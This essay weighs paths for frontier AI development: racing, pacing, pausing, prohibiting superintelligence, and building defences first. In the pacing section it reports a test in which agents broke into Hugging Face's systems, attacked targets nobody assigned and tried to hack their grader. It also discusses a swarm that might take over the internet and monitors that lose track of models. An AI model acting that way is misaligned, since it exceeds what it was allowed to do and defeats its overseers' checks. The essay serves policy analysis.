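# Choosing the direction of AI development: how to weigh the paths and who should decide

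## What is being decided and why the choice is open

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work that requires intelligence in people. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. How it develops depends partly on these companies and partly on the governments that regulate them. They can raise its capabilities faster or slower, build some kinds of system before others, and leave some kinds unbuilt. A path is a combination of the speed of development, the systems chosen, and the conditions under which developers may build them.

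By late 2026, how capable AI may become, how soon, and who decides had become explicit political questions. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may outstrip people, and called where to set them a question that "society must answer". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for laws that would slow frontier AI development but rejected a halt. Two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September would go further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, they would ban superintelligence and stop work on advanced systems until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Both bills were still in committee.

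### What the companies are building

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at each step until the model performs well. Because developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, they shape what it pursues indirectly and have to find out after training what it pursues. This is why alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, is a problem.

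Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI still describes it as a future development. The Sanders and Casar bills define it more broadly to also include any AI that can destroy or disempower humanity, so their ban could apply to a system solely because it is that dangerous.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. Engineers already hand part of their research to models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that Amodei uses the term for the full form, in which an AI reworks its own code, design and training, then makes the next improvement or builds a successor, all without human involvement. In that case, human researchers would no longer set the pace, and they would lose the points at which they now look at a new model and decide what to do with it.

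AI progress is already fast, though estimates of its speed vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of whether governments could still restrain AI at a later date, collects estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, points out that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By Patel's account, a leading model in 2026 took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration in progress at Anthropic, perhaps 80% of it. Smith warns that METR's estimate rests on data that outsiders cannot check, and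 it is disputed whether AI speeding up its own development could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

### The parts of the decision

Any decision about the direction of AI has five parts: the options, the outcomes each might lead to, the probabilities of those outcomes, the values used to rank them, and the decider. A small decision by Anthropic has all five. Mynavi News reported that the company postponed the start of pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay, of at least six weeks, was meant to protect the weights better and improve alignment.

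A private company had to choose whether to start on schedule, wait, or wait longer. It kept the last option open and will delay the start again if the safeguards look inadequate in January. The possible outcomes included a safer model, a safer model that arrives too late to matter commercially, and a six-week delay with no benefit. Nobody can look up the probability that six weeks of security work prevents a serious failure. The choice also depends on value judgments about how much lost revenue an avoided failure is worth and whether losses to strangers matter as much as losses to shareholders. The company made the decision, although a mistake would also have affected people outside it.

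The parts are not independent. Amodei objects to people who treat AI development as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He has an interest in this claim, since Anthropic's founding rationale depends on it, but his logic is right. Each path has its own probability of catastrophe, so "how likely is catastrophe?" has no answer until someone specifies what people will do. A person can also agree about the options and the odds and still object to who is deciding. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), by a philosopher and a former White House adviser, raises this objection. It argues that building AI that matches the median human at every cognitive task is a choice, and that a few people at even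 fewer companies are currently making it.

### The inevitability argument

All this presupposes that there is a choice, which many people doubt. They argue that if many actors can build a technology, and it gives whoever has it a large economic or military advantage over whoever does not, then at least one of them will build it unless they can bind one another. If they cannot, those who abstain affect only who builds it first.

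In a classic 1993 passage that Smith reprints, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it". Laws against such machines, he wrote, would merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". Smith is a little more hopeful. He thinks a sufficiently frightened world could slow AI but never stop it, and that slowing it would gain little. If an intelligence explosion begins at some threshold of capability, halving the rate of progress moves the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030.

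But this concedes that there is a choice, even if it is only between 2032 and 2037. How much that choice matters depends on what people can do with five years. Smith expects safety research to fall behind as soon as progress becomes explosive, in which case the extra years would help very little. But that forecast is contested, and the inevitability argument was supposed to work without such forecasts. It also leaves open who builds the system and with what safeguards.

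The argument's premises are also questionable, because a builder gains an advantage only if it keeps control of what it has built. A government that believed a superintelligence would escape its makers would have no reason to build one, so the terrified governments Vinge describes would keep racing only if they rated the advantage above the danger. Defenders of the argument can answer that one optimistic builder is enough to keep development going. That is a good answer if many actors can build a superintelligence, but that number depends on who has the chips and the expertise, and policy can change that.

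Believing that AI development cannot be restrained also makes restraint less likely. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee and was in a better position than most to bring about a pause, said he did not think one was going to happen. Legislators who treat restraint as hopeless do not legislate, which makes their prediction come true.

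*Shared (Mis)Understandings* also charges the industry with inconsistency for describing AI as unstoppable but so fragile that regulation might stall it. The two claims seem compatible, since AI might be unstoppable worldwide even if the US could easily lose its lead, and Dally did speak of preserving that lead. But then the worry is about competitors, and agreements with them might in principle address that worry.

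### Asilomar and human cloning

In the 1970s a group of biologists held back from a powerful technique they knew how to use, contrary to the argument's prediction that people do not. The technique was splicing together genetic material from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the controversy to the experiments of two Stanford graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, which stirred both fear and excitement. Mertz's plan led to a first safety conference in 1973.

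In 1974 a group of scientists published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing the episode with later disputes over gene editing, describes both. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into plasmids, pieces of DNA that copy themselves. The other joined DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses to self-copying DNA. About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They refined the pause, lifted part of it, and drew up voluntary safety guidelines for the work that would go ahead.

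The restraint extended beyond one country. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key part in the guidelines in both Europe and North America. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that the local rules Greater Boston adopted after the conference enabled the commercial biotechnology industry there instead of hindering research.

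Asilomar is therefore a real but limited precedent. Researchers chose when and how to proceed, and they proceeded fairly soon, as Vinge would have expected.

Human reproductive cloning, the making of a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person, comes closer to being a technology that societies have refused. Biologists had cloned a sheep by 1996, but many countries have outlawed cloning humans, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child has been born. Lazar and Pascal cite cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose. But few people wanted human cloning, and a country that forbids it gives up no wealth or security, so there was little of the pressure that the inevitability argument depends on.

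As in the Asilomar case, some of the people building AI raised the alarm themselves, and as in both cases, the debate began before the worst effects could appear. In terms of cost, AI is easier to restrain than either. Graduate students could splice DNA, whereas training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures. A few factories make virtually all the high-end AI chips, relatively few large data centres hold most of the installed computing power, and fairly few researchers can advance the frontier.

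This advantage shrinks over time. Given Barnett's range for efficiency gains, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need between 28 and about 11,000 in two years. Once trained, a model runs on a single cluster of only a few chips.

The potential profit from AI works against restraint. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate subcommittee that AI with general human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, though he offered no evidence for the figure at the hearing. Even heavily discounted, it is far more than anyone expected from gene splicing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of economic arguments, notes that there are few precedents for regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because hardly any have existed. It concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic impact, but finds no compelling reason to be confident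 that the delay would last several decades. Having so few precedents is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that regulation would fail.

Military use may be the largest difference between the Asilomar case and frontier AI. The scientists at Asilomar had no authority over armies. States dealt with germ warfare separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare the two events in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, noting that individual scientists organised the conference and nation states organised the convention. With frontier AI, the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and a military command, so it is hard to leave civilian use to scientists and military use to diplomats. Barnett warns that states may be unwilling to let anyone track the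 chips in their military data centres.

### Why timing is part of the choice

Asilomar took place before the industry existed, which is often the only time when restraint is easy, but also when people know least. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. People can easily steer a young technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time wide use reveals those effects, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in the same year, in a passage that *Shared (Mis)Understandings* quotes, that people have the most freedom to choose when a technique is first introduced, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix the early commitments.

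*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, describes a mismatch between leverage and interest among those who could govern AI. Those best placed to steer AI early may have little wish to, so the period when steering is easiest can pass unused.

The main unknown for AI is whether methods that align today's models will work on much stronger ones. The loss of control could also be sudden. Barnett sorts the developments that would prevent later restraint by how hard they are to undo. He counts AI companies' political influence as reversible, the spread of chips to untracked owners and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A government could order such a model deleted, but it could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived, because the weights of the leading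 openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Waiting therefore has consequences. It allows time to learn more, but that knowledge is useful only to someone who can still act on it. Acting early also has risks, since a rule made in ignorance may forbid harmless work or miss the real danger. The biologists of the 1970s avoided the worst of these problems by pausing a narrow range of work for a short time and relaxing the limits as they refined their view of the risks. The same approach would work for AI only if experiments on weaker models taught developers something reliable about stronger ones, and nobody has established that they do.

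Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends caution because the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it. He wants governments to secure the ability to restrain AI now, whether or not they ever use it, and he considers the present burden relatively small. This is plausible for tracking chips. But he also lists continued algorithmic progress among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse. A government can hold that progress back only by restricting research now, which is part of the restraint it hoped to postpone.

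## Racing, pacing, pausing and prohibiting

Barnett wants governments to be able to restrain AI development, which leaves open how much they should restrain it. Most people who answer that question defend one of four paths. Racing means building more capable AI as fast as money, chips and talent allow, and dealing with risks as they appear. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Pausing means temporarily halting the development of AI above some level, with a condition for resuming. Prohibition means a standing legal ban on building a defined class of AI, such as superintelligence.

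The paths differ in speed and in what the developer does when nobody knows whether the next model is safe. On a racing path, the developer builds it. On a pacing path, the developer builds it after a wait or a test, unless an authority objects. Under a pause or a prohibition, the developer does not build it until somebody shows that it is safe enough. People who agree about the dangers of AI can still choose different paths because they disagree about who should carry the burden of proof.

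### Racing

The strongest argument for racing is that people who are ill now could die waiting for cures. Amodei (2026) opposes racing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people who would have been cured will die if AI is delayed by a year. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he called those deaths "a form of murder". The economic argument is similar, since people who stay poor for an extra decade because of a delay cannot get those years back.

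Andreessen assumes that faster AI development means earlier cures. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a startup that aims to automate all work and does not oppose moving fast, gives a reason to doubt this. Talking to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*, he compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. This makes racing less worrying in one respect, because AI that depends on changes in the rest of the economy cannot get far ahead of it. But cures also depend on clinical trials and hospitals, so a few months' delay at the frontier may postpone them by less than that.

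The US administration's main argument against slowing AI development is competition with China. Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, an American slowdown would let an authoritarian government take the lead in AI and would make nobody safer.

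Amodei also fears authoritarian AI, so he and the administration disagree mostly about how much of the American lead to give up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary hostile to Amodei, reports his estimate that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If that is right, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. The US could delay that long once or twice and stay ahead, but it could not keep doing so unless China slowed down as well. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for this problem to arise.

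Another argument for racing is that past alarms were false. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, points out that the people behind Anthropic worried about GPT-2, an early language model that now looks quaint, in 2019. He allows that they may be right this time, but adds that a pause would suit Anthropic, which would keep earning revenue while its competitors stood still. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was harsher. When Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world should be able to slow AI down, he replied that the company wanted the government "to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

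Sacks has a point about consistency, but an inconsistent company can still be right. A record of false alarms is a better argument, because it is a good reason to discount the same people's next forecast. That argument is much weaker once what they warned about has begun to happen.

Defenders of racing seldom say in advance what would make them slow down. On a capability-first path, the trigger for slowing down is harm that has already occurred. The most serious objection is that a large enough failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. A defender can reply that small failures will come first, and that engineers learn more from real failures than from imagined ones. Aviation became safe largely this way. But the reply works only if people change course after the small failures. One such AI failure occurred in July 2026, and two months later Trump still refused to slow down. His administration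 did, however, agree with AI companies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends some outside evaluation.

### Amodei's case for pacing

The failure happened during a test, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

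Amodei uses the incident to argue that the same level of misalignment becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. He fears that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation.

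The incident is good evidence that present training methods can produce agents that behave this way. Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he blames them partly on faulty training environments that the company failed to filter out. The six to twelve months are his own estimate, and much depends on it. One could also blame the incident on careless engineering, which developers could remedy by engineering more carefully. Amodei would agree, but he thinks they need more time to do that than they have in the current race.

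His September essay proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors may not normally make such agreements, so the US government would have to grant them an exemption from antitrust law.
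3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei has in mind something like the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and he regards a similar speed limit on recursive self-improvement as barely achievable.

The companies would spend the time on alignment, testing, running their operations more carefully, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no calculation for this, and it would be hard to give one.

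Infobae objected that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do alone was to let others watch it, and that any real slowdown always depended on somebody else. This criticism was fair in September but less so by the end of November, because Anthropic had postponed training its next model by six weeks. That is still a modest sacrifice, so the second essay turns to the law.

### Five principles and a waiting period

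Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives them in some detail:

1. Developers assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally. They make serious incidents public.
2. A government agency, or a third party that the government licenses, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can follow a clear procedure to block its release, its internal use or its training.
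3. Companies admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
4. Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of the next generation.
5. Authorities can stop the training or deployment of any model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The last of these is a safety-first rule, since it lets capabilities advance only when developers meet stated conditions. The waiting period is a speed limit, because it would apply even to a model that had passed every test.

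Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes the proposal, under which the wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, in a passage reprinted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A control rod absorbs some of the particles that sustain the reaction, which helps prevent a runaway in which each round of fission sets off a larger one. The wait would similarly slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and researchers would keep the chance to study a model before it helped to build anything. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

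Even if building a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would hold developers to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. That would limit a fully automated loop, but not how much each generation could improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI similarly says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) that the waiting periods are "too fast", and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from where it is now.

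The phrase "much more capable" could also let a series of small improvements escape the wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If each was only a little better than the one before, the wait might never have begun, even though the last might have been much better than anything available in September. Legislators could fix this by measuring gains over a whole year.

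Elon Musk, who also supports pacing, has suggested a weaker measure. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would help limit misuse by customers but would not affect the loop Amodei worries about, which runs inside the companies. Amodei's principles cover internal use for that reason.

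Supporters of pacing also differ on how fast AI should advance. The policy writer Dean Ball signed a public letter calling for pacing. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. A person could therefore support pacing and still expect AI progress to speed up.

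Others object to who would be in control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning it and asks why the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries about the regulator instead. He calls it the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

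Amodei can answer Karpf fairly easily, since he too wants legislation and says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Le Pogam is harder to answer, because clear procedures and evaluators who publish freely would make abuse more visible but would not make the officials competent. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the rules would constrain companies even if the officials were honest. A company could probably satisfy a risk-assessment law on paper alone.

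Amodei favors pacing, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi asks how the company would find that out. This seems to be the main gap in the case for pacing, because Amodei describes in detail how to slow down but not what evidence would show that slowing down was not enough.

### OpenAI's moving limit

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a limit on how far AI may outstrip people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning whether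 people can still follow what a model is doing, because stronger models have proved harder to monitor.

To tell when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time, and before each word it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

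perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same uncertainty as a random choice among twenty words. Perplexity falls steadily as models improve, and Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. A single number like this is attractive as a common measure, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores.

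The number has serious limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits it is hard to compare between companies, partly because models read fragments of words and each company divides text differently. He also concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much better at hard problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI computes them on its own private code. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text without comparing the model with a person, so somebody would still have to decide which score puts AI too far ahead of people.

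According to Diario TI, the proposals differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies, and Amodei relies on the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI was more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested a cap on the yearly growth of frontier capability and an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect developers.

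The two proposals also rest on different fears. Amodei wants time so that developers can align their models, and if they succeeded, most of his reason for slowing down would disappear. Altman and Brockman want a limit even on perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. On their view, a system could do exactly what its users intend and still be too intelligent to build, at least until people can understand it better. At any given moment, OpenAI's limit would prohibit everything above it. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, Altman says this is a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

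### Pausing

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. It was published in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading company paused, and Musk, who was among the signatories, launched his own AI company the same year.

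Amodei thinks this pause would have made little sense, because nobody could have said how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to study, so extra time would be more useful now than it would have been then.

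Advocates of a pause can reasonably reply that the letter set out work for the six months. Developers and independent experts were to agree on shared safety protocols, and policymakers were to work on regulators, audits and liability. None of that required a model capable of deception. Laws take years to pass, and companies could have started in 2023 on the evaluators and standards that Amodei now wants quickly. He partly concedes this when he says that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation. His argument shows that a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment research, but it does not refute the value of a pause for institutions.

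Amodei opposes a pause today because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be developed safely. thezvi replies that the worry about China counts against a halt by Americans alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome a pause that all relevant parties joined. This is the right question because whether such a pause is feasible is separate from whether it is desirable, and if Amodei would reject even a universal pause, China is not his reason.

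In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Scientific American reports that, for a pause to hold, the company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed down. It loosely modeled this on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Outlook Business quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, calling the statement a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option Anthropic did not plan to take. A company can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now. But Anthropic had earlier dropped a promise to pause on its own if it could not put its safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had concluded some such promises made sense only if others matched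 them.

The most serious objection to a pause, even a universal one, is that the first training run after it could produce a bigger jump in capability than any before, with less warning. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Advocates can reply that governments should lift the pause gradually, allowing slightly larger models each time developers meet the safety conditions. That is sensible, and it would make the end of the pause a form of pacing.

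Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models one at a time is doomed, Common Dreams reports. They say neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The same ignorance would make it hard to know when to end a pause. But during a pause, a model would stay unbuilt if tests were inconclusive, whereas under pacing it may well be allowed.

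### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did politicians and public figures from the left and right. It calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

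Both conditions must be met, so neither scientific agreement nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the ban. The ban also has no end date, so it continues unless someone makes the case for ending it, whereas a six-month pause expires unless someone extends it. It is narrower than the 2023 letter because it lets developers build AI that falls short of superintelligence. Its supporters can therefore accept much of the medical argument for speed, as long as weaker or more specialised systems can find the cures.

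The main argument for going further than pacing is that slowing down does not remove the danger. If nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, and a few more years would not change this, a slower path leads to the same catastrophe later. Sanders, whose bill with Casar would ban superintelligence, says that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes and not merely ease off the gas pedal. Amodei also describes a journey, but his has a treacherous stretch that careful people can get through. The choice between pacing and a ban therefore depends a good deal on whether one or two extra years would let researchers solve alignment. If they would, pacing saves lives that would be lost under a ban. If they would not, pacing postpones the disaster and may make people feel safer than they are.

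Nobody can settle this at present, and the uncertainty favours prohibition somewhat more than its critics acknowledge. A society that wrongly bans superintelligence can repeal the ban, but Barnett considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. This does not show that a ban is right, because any deaths that superintelligence might have prevented during the ban would also be irreversible.

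Critics can object that the conditions may be impossible to meet. Scientists would have to agree on the safety of a kind of system that nobody had built, and the statement names no one to judge when they agree or when the public does. A ban that looks conditional could turn out to be permanent. Supporters may accept this and say that if scientists can never agree that superintelligence is controllable, nobody should build it. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which commits OpenAI to something close to this view. But OpenAI would keep advancing towards superintelligence threshold by threshold, without first waiting for the scientific consensus that a prohibition would require.

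A ban would also be hard to enforce. A developer may not know before training a model whether the ban will cover it, so an effective law would probably have to restrict large training runs well short of superintelligence. Governments would have to monitor chips, data centres and perhaps researchers worldwide for as long as the ban lasted. SiliconANGLE reports that Altman worries people who are frightened of AI will give up a lot of liberty for safety. Supporters can reply that governments need not monitor ordinary people while so few organisations can train frontier models, though monitoring would have to spread as training becomes cheaper.

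| Path | What it prescribes | What would change the course | Best argument | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Build more capable AI as fast as possible and deal with risks as they appear | Serious harm that has already happened | Delay costs lives and may give the lead to an authoritarian state | Some failures may leave no chance to learn from them |
| Pacing | Keep building, with waiting periods, outside tests and safeguards at each level of capability | Evidence that a model lacks adequate safeguards; for Amodei, a belief that safe AI is impossible | Today's models show researchers what to fix, if they have time to fix it | Progress could still accelerate, and nobody can reliably test how dangerous a model is |
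| Pausing | Halt development above a set level for a limited time | Agreed safety protocols, or rules and institutions that are ready to enforce them | Institutions need time, and an inconclusive safety test should not let a model through | Chips and better methods accumulate, so a sudden jump may follow |
| Prohibition | Ban superintelligence while allowing other AI | Scientific consensus on safety and control, together with strong public buy-in | Slowing down does not help if nobody learns to control superintelligence | The conditions may never hold, and enforcement could become very intrusive |

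## Choosing which kinds of AI to build first

Some people think that what AI developers build first matters more than whether they slow down or pause, because a dangerous invention does far less harm if a defence against it already exists. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives the example of the diseases that long sea voyages brought to the Americas. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after those voyages, and he thinks having vaccines first would have prevented massive pandemics. Slower shipbuilding would only have postponed the pandemics, unless somebody had used the time to develop vaccines.

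### Differential development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this idea differential technological development. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to arrive before biological weapons. He proposed it because, like Vinge, he expected bans to fail, at least for profitable technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Governments and funders can still influence when such technologies arrive.

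In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly. House locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Bostrom's argument is also weaker for frontier AI than for most software, because frontier training does depend on a few large chip factories, at least for now.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, one of whom is Sandberg, developed the principle further in a 2022 paper. They distinguish four kinds of technology:

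- Risk-increasing technologies do harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful. Sandberg's examples include the code locks that the US began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying its source, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

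The principle has a political advantage over restraint. If ten laboratories could each release something dangerous, all ten have to hold back, whereas if ten foundations could each pay for a vaccine, only one has to do it. Sandberg concludes that having many independent decision-makers, which makes restraint so difficult, makes protective work more likely.

But the funders have to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. It looked purely defensive, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Bostrom himself counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call superintelligence protective, and he wonders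 whether the label depends on which danger people currently worry about. AI is also a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for such technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed.

### A worked example

Suppose that in year 4 AI enables small groups to design a dangerous virus, and that vaccines and air filters good enough to stop it arrive in year 6. Suppose also that each year in between carries a 5% chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, but they show how order and speed interact. If p is the yearly chance of disaster and g is the gap in years, then

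total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^g.

With a two-year gap, this is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 6 | 5% | 9.75% |
| Defence comes a year earlier | Year 4 | Year 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Everything takes a quarter longer | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 5% | About 12% |
| Everything takes a quarter longer, and each year is safer | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4% | About 9.7% |
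| Only the danger comes a year later | Year 5 | Year 6 | 5% | 5% |

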